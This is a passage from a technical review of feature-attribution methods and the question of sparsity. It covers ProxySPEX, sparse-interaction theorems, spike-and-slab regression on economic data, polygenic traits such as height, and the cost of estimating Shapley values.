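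Part of this hierarchy comes from the Fourier representation itself. If a model responds only when three words occur together, that one effect produces eight Fourier coefficients of equal magnitude, one for every subset of the three words. The hierarchy may therefore be little more than a sign that these models often respond to words occurring together, but that is enough for ProxySPEX to work.

ProxySPEX has four steps:

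1. It masks random subsets of the features and records the model's outputs.
2. It fits gradient boosted trees to the results. These are a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones.
3. It calculates the Fourier coefficients of the trees exactly, without further model calls, and keeps the largest. About 200 were enough to match the faithfulness of the full set.
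4. It re-estimates these coefficients by regression if that improves the predictions for masks that it has set aside.

The hierarchy matters in the second step. A decision tree splits on one feature at a time and chooses the split that helps most, so it can easily find a group of features if some of them already have an effect by themselves.

Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with SPEX and with a lasso on separate features, the kind of surrogate that ContextCite uses. They gave each method between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n model calls. They chose this budget assuming that the number of important coefficients grows in proportion to n, which is very different from assuming that only a handful of features matter.

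| Task | Features | Features per input | Inputs | Model calls per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Words | 256–512 | 20 | 4,100–37,000 |
| HotpotQA | Sentences | 64–128 | 50 | 770–7,200 |
| DROP | Words | 256–512 | 50 | 4,100–37,000 |
| MS-COCO (captioned images) | Image patches and words | 60–85 | 50 | 710–4,400 |

ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than the lasso on average, and it needed about a tenth as many model calls as SPEX to reach the same faithfulness. SPEX was competitive with the lasso only at the largest of these model-call budgets. As the number of masks grew, the lasso stopped improving while ProxySPEX continued to improve. More masks reduce sampling error, so the remaining gap probably comes from effects that a sum of separate scores cannot express.

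The hierarchy assumption can also fail. Butler and colleagues built a function from ten random groups of five features, in which no smaller group had any effect. The function was very sparse, but the boosted trees performed poorly because no single split gave a useful signal. They also acknowledge that interactions are harder to read than separate scores, and a list of 200 coefficients is not a short explanation.

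### When interactions have to be sparse

SPEX and ProxySPEX take sparse interactions for granted. Qihan Ren and colleagues proved in 2024 that a network's interactions must be sparse if it meets three conditions, which Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) restate in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*. Let ū(k) be the average rise in output, compared with a fully masked input, when k features are visible. The conditions are:

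- Bounded order: no combination of more than M features has an effect, so I(T) = 0 whenever |T| > M.
- Rising output: showing more features does not lower the average output, so ū(k′) ≤ ū(k) whenever k′ ≤ k.
- Gradual loss of confidence: masking does not reduce the average output too abruptly, so ū(k′) ≥ (k′/k)ᵖ ū(k) for some constant p > 0. With p = 2, half of the features must preserve at least a quarter of the rise.

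Zhang and colleagues consider these conditions common. They argue that very high-order interactions usually represent overfitted patterns, which a well-trained network is unlikely to learn. They also argue that networks often have to classify partly hidden objects and so learn to rely on whatever is visible. The second argument is more convincing for photographs than for text, because a half-hidden dog still looks like a dog, while deleting one "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

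Bounded order already assumes much of the conclusion, since it rules out nearly all of the 2ⁿ combinations. The other two conditions concern averages, in which positive and negative effects can cancel. Suppose a model takes 100 words and adds 1 for each visible word. When both words in a pair are visible, it also adds 10 for half of the 4,950 possible pairs and subtracts 10 for the other half. The pair effects cancel on average, so ū(k) = k and the model meets all three conditions, with M = 2 and p = 1. The model still has 5,050 separate effects, one for every word and every pair, which is sparse compared with 2¹⁰⁰ but far too many for a person to read as an explanation.

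Two checks from 2026 measured sparsity directly, and in both, a small fraction of the interactions were strong and the great majority were close to zero. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, examined 12 combinations of a language model and a dataset, with 20 prompts for each. The models ranged from BERT-large to Qwen2.5-14B, and the texts came from finance datasets and Wikipedia. In each prompt, they selected ten meaningful words, left the rest of the text in place and ran the model on all 1,024 ways of masking the ten. The output was the log-odds of a particular next word or word fragment. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar check on four combinations of model and dataset, also with 20 inputs for each.

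The method used in these checks favours this result. It describes the outputs with AND effects, which require every word in a group to be visible, and OR effects, which require at least one. Ten words allow 2,046 such effects, about twice as many as there are outputs, so infinitely many combinations of effects fit perfectly. Lou and colleagues choose the one with the smallest sum of absolute effects, which favours sparse solutions, as the lasso does. Even for random outputs, this could set half of the effects to zero. The measured effects fall off much more steeply than that, so the method probably doesn't produce the whole pattern. Running it on randomly shuffled outputs would show how much it contributes.

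Both checks and the theorem also share a co-author, Quanshi Zhang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University. And a sparse explanation can still be long. When Lou and colleagues compared pairs of models, they found between 2 and 22 interactions per prediction that both models shared, and between 58 and 78 that they did not. The unshared effects largely cancelled out, like the pairs in the example above. A list of 60 to 100 effects is short compared with 2,046, but it is six to ten times as long as a list of the ten words.

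### Parity, long reasoning and the effect of masking

Parity, a standard hard case, shows that the theorem's three conditions are not necessary for sparsity, though they are sufficient. Suppose a model determines whether the number of ones among 20 binary features is even, and that masking a feature means averaging over its two possible values. The model then has no confidence in either answer until all 20 features are visible. This violates the condition of gradual loss of confidence, as well as bounded order for any M below 20. Yet the interactions are extremely sparse, because only one Möbius coefficient is non-zero.

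Sparsity helps little in practice here, because only about one random mask in a million leaves all 20 features visible. SPEX would almost certainly record nothing but zeros.

If masking instead sets a feature to zero and all 20 features start as ones, masking any single feature reverses the answer. The outputs then have one non-zero Fourier coefficient and more than a million non-zero Möbius coefficients. The model and the input are the same as before, so whether the interactions look sparse can depend on how the analyst fills in masked features.

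Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, used parity to test a Fourier method that looks for a small set of features that a classifier's decisions depend on. The method assumes that the features are independent and varies their values instead of masking them. It found the best set in all 130 runs. A greedy method that adds one feature at a time succeeded in only 7 of 120 runs with parities of two or more features, because no feature helps until the set is complete. The trees in ProxySPEX have a similar weakness. But the Fourier method stopped working at about 60 features, because the squared coefficients were spread over so many features that none passed its threshold.

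Long reasoning could resemble parity if an answer depends on 20 premises and fails when any one is missing. Existing tests provide little evidence about such cases. Every HotpotQA question that Kang and colleagues used can be answered from at most three sentences. Lou and colleagues explain one predicted word or word fragment at a time and acknowledge that their interactions may not describe multi-step reasoning. The counting and sorting questions in DROP are closer to long reasoning, but each concerns a single paragraph.

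Random masking also makes high-order interactions hard to detect. SPEX and ProxySPEX hide about half of the features in each run, so an effect that requires ten visible words appears in only one in 1,024 masks. It contributes about 1/256 as much to the variance of the outputs as an equally large effect of a single word. A surrogate can therefore omit it and still have an R² close to 1, even if the effect determines the model's answer on the full text. A high R² mainly shows that the model's response is sparse when about half the words are hidden.

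Butler and colleagues also tested inputs closer to the original text by removing from the complete input the features that each method identified as most influential. Removing the features identified by ProxySPEX changed the output over 20% more than removing those identified by the lasso. Interactions therefore matter for nearly complete inputs too, although this test cannot show how many there are.

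### Building few interactions into the model

Instead of assuming that a finished model has few interactions, one can train a model that cannot have many. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, study neural additive models of the form

F(x) = b + Σ f_T(x_T),

where each f_T is a small neural network that sees only the features in one group T. If every group contains a single feature, the model has no interactions. The designer decides which larger groups to allow, so the sparsity is a known property of the model.

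Refaeli and colleagues look for the smallest set of features that guarantees a prediction, meaning that the prediction stays the same however the other features vary within a given range. For models without interactions, the number of queries to a verification program needed to find this set grows only in proportion to the size of the model. They prove that once features interact, the problem can be as hard, in terms of computational complexity, as it is for unrestricted neural networks, even if no group of interacting features exceeds a fixed size.

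The difficulty depends on how the groups overlap. If x₁ interacts with x₂, x₂ with x₃, and so on, 99 pairs are enough to link 100 features into a single chain, and a change in one feature can affect the roles of others all along it. If the features instead form clusters of limited size, with no interactions between clusters, the number of verification queries is again proportional to the size of the model.

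This restriction reduced accuracy little or not at all on nine tabular datasets. Compared with models that allowed every pair of features to interact, the clustered models were more accurate on three datasets, equally accurate on four and less accurate on two, by at most about 1.1 percentage points. Their explanations were often much shorter than those from greedy searches, which remove one feature at a time as long as the guarantee still holds. On HELOC, a dataset of credit applications, the smallest sufficient set contained 21% of the features on average, while the sets from two greedy searches on the same models contained 55% and 62%.

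Larger groups of features do seem to improve accuracy on some data. On a dataset of bicycle rentals, accuracy rose from 91.6% with pairs to 93.0% with groups of up to four, though Refaeli and colleagues also allowed larger clusters in the second case. Finding the smallest explanations was then much harder for their algorithm.

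## The case that prediction often rests on many small effects

A method that assumes sparsity returns a short list of features even when hundreds matter. Some researchers therefore suspect that much of the reported sparsity comes from the methods rather than the data.

A calculation shows how the lasso can mislead in this way. Suppose an analyst has 200 observations of 100 uncorrelated features, which together explain half of the variation in an outcome. All variables have variance one, and the non-zero coefficients follow a normal distribution. If only five features matter, a typical coefficient is about 0.32. If all 100 matter, it is about 0.07, because twenty times as many features share the same predictive power. A common rule for choosing the lasso penalty sets every estimate below 0.19 in absolute value to zero. The lasso then keeps about three features on average in both cases. When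 all 100 features matter, the roughly 97 that it drops account for about 87% of the explained variation. The number of features the lasso keeps therefore does not indicate how many matter.

### Letting the data choose

To find out how sparse a problem is, one needs a method that can give either answer. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, built such a method for linear regression. It starts from a "spike-and-slab" prior, a set of assumptions about each coefficient βᵢ before the data come in:

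- with probability 1 − q, βᵢ is exactly zero (the spike);
- with probability q, βᵢ comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ²γ², where σ² is the noise variance (the slab).

The inclusion probability q determines how many predictors enter the model. The second parameter, γ², determines how strongly the model shrinks the included coefficients towards zero. A low q with a high γ² describes a few large effects, while a q near 1 with a low γ² describes many small ones. When q equals 1, the method is a form of ridge regression.

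Keeping the two parameters separate is essential. A model that could not shrink its coefficients could avoid overfitting only by dropping predictors, so it would find sparsity almost regardless of the data. Giannone and colleagues gave all values of q from 0 to 1 equal prior probability. They did the same for the share of variance that the predictors explain, which for k predictors with variance one is

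R² = qkγ² / (qkγ² + 1).

For a given R², doubling q halves γ², so the prior does not favour dropping predictors over shrinking them.

They first tested the method on simulated data with 100 predictors and 200 observations. Either 5, 10 or all 100 predictors had an effect, and together they explained 5%, 25% or 50% of the variance. They simulated 100 datasets for each of the nine combinations. When the predictors explained 25% or 50% of the variance, the most probable value of q was usually close to the truth, even when all 100 had an effect. When they explained only 5%, it tended towards zero, so the method erred on the side of sparsity. The lasso's count was reasonably accurate only when few predictors mattered and predictability was high.

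The method can also overestimate density. If a few relevant predictors are closely correlated with a large group of irrelevant ones, a combination of the irrelevant predictors can substitute for the relevant ones. The estimate of q may then be high even though the true model is sparse.

Giannone and colleagues applied the method to six well-known economic datasets:

| Dataset | Outcome | Candidate predictors | Observations | Most probable q |
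|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro 1 | Monthly growth of US industrial production | 130 | 659 | About 0.23 |
| Macro 2 | Economic growth of countries, 1960–1985 | 60 | 90 | Near 1 |
| Finance 1 | Yearly US stock returns in excess of Treasury bills | 16 | 68 | 1, but almost any value is plausible |
| Finance 2 | Monthly returns of individual US stocks | 144 | 1.4 million | Intermediate |
| Micro 1 | Change in murder rates of US states | 284 | 576 | Near 0 |
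| Micro 2 | Court rulings on government takings of property | 138 | 312 | Near 1 |

Only the murder data favoured a very small number of predictors. Squared income was in the model 65% of the time, another predictor about 10%, and the rest much less often. This may reflect real sparsity or just weak predictors, since q also tended towards zero in the simulations when the predictors had little power.

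In the other five datasets, it was unclear which predictors belonged in the model. For industrial production, a q of 0.23 implies a model with about 30 of the 130 predictors, but the method did not consistently exclude any of the 130. Many different sets fit about equally well, probably in part because economic indicators carry overlapping information. Some predictors stood out more clearly only when Giannone and colleagues restricted attention to low values of q. An analyst who insists on a small model from the start will therefore see a pattern that the data do not support.

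Giannone and colleagues also found that averages over models of at most five or ten predictors generally predicted new data less accurately than an average over models of all sizes. The murder data were an exception, and size made little difference for yearly stock returns. Picking the single best small model usually made predictions worse still, and variants of the lasso rarely beat the full average. But the ridge model, which uses every predictor, made comparatively inaccurate point forecasts of the court rulings.

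### How much depends on the prior

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, Fava and Lopes (2020) responded to a working-paper version of this study and argued that the spike-and-slab prior itself favours density. A useless predictor with a tiny coefficient changes the model's fit about as little as leaving the predictor out, so the fit gives little basis for excluding it. For example, two predictors of yearly stock returns were in the model 46% and 44% of the time, although their coefficients were about as likely to be positive as negative.

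To test this, they added two columns of random numbers to each of five datasets, leaving out the individual stocks. Separately, they replaced the normal distribution with a Student's t-distribution with four degrees of freedom. The t-distribution has heavier tails, so it allows more very large coefficients, and it distinguishes more sharply between including a predictor and leaving it out.

| Dataset | How often the model included the two random predictors | Result with the heavier-tailed prior |
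|---|---|---|
| Micro 1 | 1.6% and 3.9% | One predictor still dominates |
| Macro 1 | 12.2% and 21.1% | 7 of 130 predictors included more than half the time |
| Micro 2 | 20.0% and 18.7% | 30 of 138 included more than half the time, down from 106 |
| Macro 2 | 56.1% and 55.2% | Lower inclusion rates, but similar favourites |
| Finance 1 | 71.0% and 48.4% | 2 of 16 included more than half the time |

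These results most weaken the finding about economic growth across countries. The original estimate favoured including nearly every predictor, but the same method included two columns of pure noise more than half the time, though it ranked them fifth and sixth from the bottom among 62 predictors. For yearly stock returns, the data barely changed the prior, which gives any predictor an even chance of inclusion, so rates around 50% there reflect a lack of information. The 71% may be a fluke, since Fava and Lopes drew only one pair of random columns per dataset.

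The result under the heavier-tailed prior is weaker evidence against many small effects than it seems, because a model can contain many more than seven predictors even when only seven have an inclusion probability above 50%. If each of 130 predictors had a 23% chance of inclusion, the model would contain about 30 on average, but none would exceed 50%. For the court rulings, 30 of 138 is still more than a fifth of the candidates. The published version of the original study also reports similar results using a mixture of a wide and a narrow normal distribution for the non-zero coefficients, which has heavier tails than a single normal distribution.

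Fava and Lopes also simulated 68 observations of 16 predictors, three of which affected the outcome. The method identified the right three when they explained about 46% of the outcome's variance (calculated from the variances chosen for the simulation), but made mistakes when they explained about 28%. At the lower level, the method included fewer useless predictors with the heavier-tailed prior but more often missed a real one, and no choice of prior can make up for so little data.

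The inclusion rates therefore depend on the prior and are not a reliable count of relevant predictors. The comparison on new data is more robust because it does not depend on whether a tiny coefficient counts as "included". It supports the narrower conclusion that a handful of predictors is usually too few. Fava and Lopes do not dispute this and agree that economists should not assume sparsity without statistical evidence.

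Later work in finance also suggests that prediction rests on many small effects, with one partial exception. *The Co-Pricing Factor Zoo* (2026) looks for the risk factors that explain differences in average returns between assets, using a prior that allows for few or many factors. The data strongly supported many factors. A prior that favoured few made the model less accurate, although it still outperformed earlier models from the literature. The exception is *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity*, where a sparse solution outperformed the dense one, but only slightly with the largest set of candidates. Its Sharpe ratio, which measures return per unit of risk, was 3.59, compared with 3.53 for the dense solution. Some econometricians now assume many small effects from the start. *L2-relaxation for Economic Prediction* (2025), for example, develops a method for problems in which the coefficients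 are small but not zero.

### Many equally good lists of genes

Years earlier, medical researchers had faced the same uncertainty about which predictors matter. In 2002, Laura van 't Veer and colleagues published a set of 70 genes whose activity predicts whether a breast cancer will spread within five years. Other groups published their own lists, which had almost no genes in common. The groups had studied different patients with different equipment, which alone might have explained the disagreement.

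Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, ruled this out by applying van 't Veer's method to her data. They ranked 5,852 genes by their correlation with the outcome in 77 patients, built a classifier from each consecutive group of 70 genes, and tested it on 19 other patients. Seven other groups, including the genes ranked 701 to 770, predicted the outcome as well as the top 70. They repeated the procedure with 1,000 different divisions of the 96 patients, and in more than 70% of these, at least one lower-ranked group matched or beat the top 70. With only 19 test patients, they could have missed a small advantage of the top genes, but they would have seen a large one.

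Ein-Dor and colleagues found three reasons for this: many genes were correlated with survival (1,234 by a criterion that allows about 10% false positives), the correlations were similar in size, and they varied a great deal between samples of patients. The genes in the original signature had correlations between 0.3 and 0.5, with a typical sampling error of about 0.1. When they drew new samples of 77 patients with replacement, two lists of the top 70 genes shared only about 12 on average. They concluded that the 70 genes in the original signature were not the main candidates for drug treatment, since IL-6, a gene that helps tumour cells survive, ranked only 502nd.

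Two gene signatures can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about a particular patient. Haibe-Kains, Desmedt and colleagues (2008), in *Comparison of prognostic gene expression signatures for breast cancer*, applied three published signatures to the same 198 patients and found that all three agreed for only 135 (68%). For the other third, the prognosis depended on the signature used, and so would any explanation of it.

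These findings show that genes are redundant, but not that many genes have separate effects. In the cell-division example, the genes all reflect a single cause. *Bad estimation, good prediction* likewise finds interchangeable, non-overlapping sets of features in a model where a few hidden variables drive everything. To distinguish many causes from repeated measurements of one, researchers need features that do not merely reflect one another.

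### Traits with thousands of causes

Inherited differences in DNA come closer to this. A disease does not change the DNA a person inherited, and variants that lie far apart in the genome are inherited almost independently of each other. The most common kind of variant is the single-nucleotide polymorphism (SNP), a position where people differ in one letter of the genetic code. Geneticists long expected a modest number of variants to account for most traits. In 1999, a study of autism suggested that 15 or more regions of the genome might be involved, which seemed strikingly high at the time.

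In *An expanded view of complex traits*, Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017) used height to show how far off this expectation was. An earlier study had found 697 regions significantly associated with height, but together they explained only 16% of the variation between people. Boyle and colleagues analysed all common SNPs, significant or not, modelling their effects as a mixture of zero and non-zero values. They estimated that 62% of common SNPs are associated with height, though most of these have no effect of their own and tend to accompany a nearby variant that does. About 3.8% of SNPs, or more than 100,000 variants, seemed to affect height directly.

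Like the spike-and-slab prior, such a mixture could assign tiny effects to useless features. Boyle and colleagues therefore checked their result by testing whether each SNP's apparent effect on height had the same direction in an independent group of people as in the original study. For useless SNPs, the directions would agree no more often than expected by chance. Most SNPs showed a shared direction on average, even those with p-values as high as 0.5 in the original study. The median SNP was associated with a height difference of 0.14 millimetres, about a tenth of the median for the significant SNPs.

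Whether height counts as sparse depends on whether we measure the share of variants or their number. A share of 3.8% is small, but 100,000 causes are too many for a person to read through. The small share also doesn't make the lasso practical. By the s·log(p)/n rule, the lasso would need about 1.5 million people, up to a constant factor, just to bring its excess error down to the level of the noise.

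To explain why so many variants matter, Boyle and colleagues proposed the "omnigenic" model. In this model, a modest number of core genes affect a disease directly, and a much larger number of peripheral genes affect it by influencing the core genes. Because the regulatory networks in cells are highly interconnected, almost any gene active in the relevant tissue may have some influence. Peripheral genes could outnumber core genes by 100 to 1 or more. If a typical peripheral gene had a tenth of the effect of a core gene, it would contribute about a hundredth as much to the variance, so at 100 to 1 the two groups would contribute equally. *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance* (Liu, Li and Pritchard, 2019) later gave the model a mathematical form.

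Boyle and colleagues suggest that core genes could be formally defined as a sufficient set, meaning that once their DNA variants and activity are known, the peripheral genes no longer matter. The omnigenic model therefore combines density and sparsity, because a disease depends on a huge number of DNA variants but might depend on relatively few features if researchers could measure the state of the core genes.

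Wray, Wijmenga and colleagues (2018), in *Common Disease Is More Complex Than Implied by the Core Gene Omnigenic Model*, object to the idea that only a few "core" genes have a central role in a common disease, for which they see little evidence. They agree that a very large number of variants are involved, and note that geneticists already called this the infinitesimal model. If core genes existed, one might expect rare, damaging mutations in them to stand out among patients, yet a sequencing study of 4,877 people with schizophrenia did not identify a single gene this way. This is weak evidence against core genes, because Wray and colleagues consider such studies too small. They also argue that a variant's effect size is a poor guide to its medical importance, since many approved drugs act on genes whose common variants have only small effects on disease.

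Their account also implies that the reasons one patient fell ill would make a long list, which would differ from the next patient's. In an illustration with 100 risk variants, an average person carries 20 copies. Patients usually carry more, but hardly any two patients have the same combination. Real diseases involve 10 to 1,000 times as many variants.

Later studies support parts of both views. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* (2021) found recognisable core genes, but also a very large number of small effects, even for a trait as simple as blood urate level. *Causal modeling of gene effects from regulators to programs to traits* (2025) tries to trace long lists of associated genes back to a smaller number of biological processes. It combines genetic associations with Perturb-seq, a technique that disrupts genes one at a time and measures how the activity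 of other genes changes.

The number of variants that affect height, though still large, may also be lower than Boyle and colleagues estimated. *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (2022), a study of 5.4 million people, found that 12,111 SNPs account for nearly all the heritability that common SNPs can explain. They lie in segments that cover about 21% of the genome, whereas Boyle and colleagues had expected contributions from most of it. The count is lower partly because even a study of this size misses variants with small enough effects. The SNPs explained 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry but only about 10–20% in other groups, probably because many are merely correlated with nearby causal variants, and those correlations differ between populations.

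Some small effects are much larger than others. *Genome-wide fine-mapping improves identification of causal variants* (2024) examined 48 traits and located variants that made up an estimated 0.75% of the causal ones but accounted for 17.4% of the heritability due to SNPs. It predicts that researchers with data from two million people would find 9.5% of the causal variants, which would account for 54.1% of that heritability. Someone willing to ignore half of the heritability could therefore work with a much shorter list, though for most traits it would still be far too long to read.

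### Where a few features are enough

*Simple scaling laws control the genetic architectures of human complex traits* (2025) notes that most complex traits depend on many small effects, but that the number of variants differs strikingly between traits. According to *Mapping the Genetic Landscape of Psychiatric Disorders With the MiXeR Toolset* (2025), estimates range from a few dozen variants for some substances in the blood to nearly 20,000 for post-traumatic stress disorder. Huntington's disease is sparser still, because it occurs only in people with a particular mutation in a single gene, HTT. That gene explains whether someone will develop the disease, but Wray and colleagues point out that studies of other genetic variants have helped to explain when it begins and how fast it progresses.

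A few well-chosen features can also be hard to improve on, even when thousands of others are available. *Large-scale benchmark study of survival prediction methods using multi-omics data* (Herrmann, Probst and colleagues, 2020) compared methods for predicting survival on 18 cancer datasets, each with more than 90,000 variables. It measured accuracy by the C-index, which is roughly the probability that a model correctly predicts which of two patients will die first. Guessing scores 0.5.

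| Method | Average number of variables used | C-index |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 16 | 0.546 |
| Ridge regression with separate penalties for groups of variables | 984 | 0.587 |
| Standard survival model with clinical variables only | 8 | 0.618 |
| Block forest, the best method overall | Not applicable | 0.620 |

The clinical variables included age and tumour stage, but the lasso typically selected none of them because they were outnumbered by tens of thousands of molecular measurements. The short list it produced was therefore wrong. The clinical model's success does not show that cancer survival has few causes, since tumour stage summarises a great deal of biology in one number. Each dataset also contained only 14 to 152 deaths, too few to reveal many small molecular effects even if they exist.

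## The case for explaining without structural assumptions

An analyst often doesn't know whether a prediction depends on five genes or five thousand. Some researchers want explanation methods that assume neither and would reveal whichever is true. On this view, an explanation should be short only if few features turn out to matter.

Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, defend a strict form of explanation without structural assumptions. They want every score to come from observed, unaltered data because they consider a model's behaviour on cases that never occur irrelevant to most real uses. Sarpong and Commey (2026), however, write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method."

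### Three meanings of "assumption-free"

A method can do without assumptions about three different things:

- The model's form: the method works for any model, because it uses only inputs and outputs.
- Which features matter: the method does not presuppose that only a few features, or a few combinations of them, have an effect.
- The feature distribution: the method does not presuppose how features vary together, for example that they are independent.

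Popular methods meet only some of these conditions. Integrated Gradients adds up a model's gradients along a straight line from a baseline input to the input being explained, so it cannot explain decision trees, which have no useful gradients. ContextCite works without access to a model's internals, but it uses lasso regression, which favours explanations with few features.

KernelSHAP, a widely used way to estimate Shapley values, avoids both problems. It fits a weighted linear regression to the results of ablations without assuming that the model is linear. If the regression includes every subset, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values, however nonlinear the model is.

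The feature distribution is more of a problem. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes that KernelSHAP by default treats missing features as independent of the known ones. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) points out that SHAP originally used conditional values, but the most common software now uses marginal ones. SHAP's developers came to prefer marginal values because they have a causal interpretation, showing how the output responds when someone sets a feature to a particular value. This interpretation doesn't require the features to be independent, which is necessary only if a reader takes marginal values to show what the known features reveal about the prediction.

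Li and Ting object to marginal values because they combine one person's features with another's. They accept Shapley values computed by retraining the model on every subset of the features, but this takes far too long with many features, and a retrained model is not the one being explained. Their own method, DFAX, needs only the model's predictions on existing data. For each feature, it compares how common the explained case's value is among cases that the model puts in the same class with how common it is among all other cases.

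DFAX scores one feature at a time, which amounts to a strong assumption about interactions. In John and colleagues' example, Y is 1 when exactly one of X₁ and X₂ is 1. If a model has learned this rule, DFAX gives both features a score of zero.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show why conditional values cannot be read directly from the data by averaging the model's output over all cases that match the known features exactly. With precise measurements, often no other patient matches on even one feature. Whichever feature comes first then accounts for the whole gap between the patient's score and the average, and later features add nothing. Averaging over all orders therefore gives every feature the same Shapley value, whatever the model computes.

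To get a useful answer, the analyst has to assume smoothness, meaning that similar patients are informative about one another. Sundararajan and Najmi made this assumption with data from 442 diabetes patients, counting two values as a match if they differed by less than a set threshold. Thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations gave different attributions, and the method provides no way to tell which is right.

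### The cost of all subsets

Computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating about a million subsets for 20 features and about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for 100. If each evaluation takes a tenth of a second, the first calculation takes 29 hours and the second about 4 × 10²¹ years.

Random sampling reduces this cost without assuming that few features matter. *Adalina* (2026) gives a guarantee for an unbiased version of KernelSHAP. If a model has d features and its outputs lie between −C and C, then

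(8C² d log d / ε²) · log(2/δ)

evaluations are enough to keep the total error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The total error is the square root of the summed squared errors of all d Shapley values. For outputs between −1 and 1, a total error of 0.1 and a probability of 95%, the formula gives about 180,000 evaluations for 20 features and 1.4 million for 100.

The formula is the same whether few or many features matter, but dense explanations need more precision. Suppose a model has 100 features and its prediction is 1 above the average. A total error of 0.1 then means a typical error of 0.01 per feature. That error is negligible if two features contribute 0.5 each, but if all 100 contribute 0.01 each, it is as large as the contributions. Reducing it to a tenth of that size takes 100 times as many evaluations, or about 140 million.

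These are worst-case figures, and better sampling can reduce them. One scheme, described in *PolySHAP* (2026), picks a subset size at random, with every size equally likely, then picks a random subset of that size. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) proves that with this scheme, on the order of d log² d evaluations are enough for the usual large-sample error formula to be accurate. The corresponding figure for KernelSHAP's standard scheme is d log⁴ d. For 100 features, these come to about 2,100 and 45,000 evaluations, up to constant factors.

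Many estimators also evaluate each subset together with its complement, the set of all the other features. This helps because Shapley values depend only on the differences between these paired outputs. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to speed up an adaptive method, which chooses each new pair of subsets based on earlier results. It chooses them using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that here assumes that subsets differing in few features tend to have similar outputs, and that estimates how much each feature matters. At equal total computing time, ShapleyOG was more accurate on average than non-adaptive methods when each evaluation took at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations were enough.

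ShapleyOG therefore assumes a kind of smoothness, but if the assumption is wrong, it mainly slows the method down, since the estimates still approach the true Shapley values as evaluations accumulate. A lasso with a fixed penalty, by contrast, would keep setting small effects to zero no matter how many evaluations it received.

### Estimating conditional values

Another drawback of conditional Shapley values is that each subset of features requires a separate regression to predict the model's output from those features. Training a neural network for each subset is usually too slow. TabPFN needs no training on a new table, so Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, applied it to each subset in turn.

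They measured the average squared difference between the model's output with all features and the estimated value of each subset. Part of this difference is unavoidable because a subset lacks some features, so only the gaps between methods are informative. The table gives three of their results, with the best version of TabPFN in each.

| Dataset | Features | Model to explain | Assuming independence | TabPFN | Best other method |
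|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone (age of shellfish) | 8 | Smooth regression | 9.144 | 1.142 | 1.180 |
| Diabetes (disease progression) | 10 | Linear regression | 0.196 | 0.125 | 0.126 |
| Wine (quality) | 11 | Random forest | 0.145 | 0.129 | 0.071 |

The numerical abalone features have an average correlation of 0.89, and assuming they were independent made the error far larger. TabPFN was slightly more accurate than the best earlier method and took 4 minutes instead of about 12 hours, although it ran on faster hardware. On the diabetes data, ordinary linear regression did almost as well in two seconds.

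TabPFN did much worse on the wine data, where it was only a little better than assuming independence. A random forest's output changes in jumps, and TabPFN works best for smooth models. Olsen and Christensen recommend a regression method that resembles the model to be explained, which brings back an assumption about the model's form. On a fourth dataset, Adult, with 14 features, TabPFN was slightly less accurate than tree-based methods but took three days, while they took 35. Olsen and Christensen calculated all 16,384 subsets of these features and did not test more than 14 features.

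TabPFN also has its own assumptions, learned in training from more than 100 million synthetic datasets. Olsen and Christensen tried a shortcut that had TabPFN read the complete table once and then treat the features outside each subset as missing. The error on the abalone data rose from 1.14 to 5.80, probably because the synthetic datasets rarely contained entirely empty columns. Giving TabPFN training examples with deliberately missing features largely solved this problem, but all the subsets then had to share its limit of 50,000 rows.

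None of these estimates comes with a margin of error. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) provides confidence intervals for a feature's importance across a whole dataset. It defines importance as the average reduction in squared error when the feature is added to a subset. The method fits a copula, which describes how features depend on one another but not their individual distributions, and uses it to draw plausible values for the features missing from the subset.

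Averaging the model's output over a limited number of draws adds noise, and squaring the error would turn this noise into an upward bias. Gnasso therefore splits the draws into two batches, calculates the error in each and multiplies the two errors. Because the batches are independent, their noise cancels on average.

In simulations with 500 observations and five independent features, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true importance 91–96% of the time. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, coverage fell to 73% and 68% for those two, and larger samples did not fix the problem. With the wrong type of copula, coverage was 80% and 88%. The theory requires continuous features and an estimate of their dependence whose error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of observations. Gnasso tested at most eight features and expects a straightforward calculation to take a lot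 of computation beyond about 100.

In each of Gnasso's two real datasets, on concrete strength and California house prices, all eight features had statistically significant importance. A method that favoured short lists of features might have hidden this. But the result does not prove that the models used all eight, since a feature that a model ignores can still have positive conditional importance.

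Whitehouse and colleagues developed intervals for the average size of marginal Shapley values. The values describe the true relationship between the features and the outcome, not a particular trained model. Inserting a fitted model into the formula would give valid intervals only if the model's error shrank faster than 1/√n, which flexible models cannot achieve, so the method adds correction terms. It requires a bounded outcome, and combining feature values from different cases must always produce a case that could exist. Data that record the numbers of rooms and bedrooms in a house would violate this second condition, because no house has more bedrooms than rooms.

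### What exact scores can fail to reveal

Even exact attributions may not answer the question a user has in mind. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for methods with two properties:

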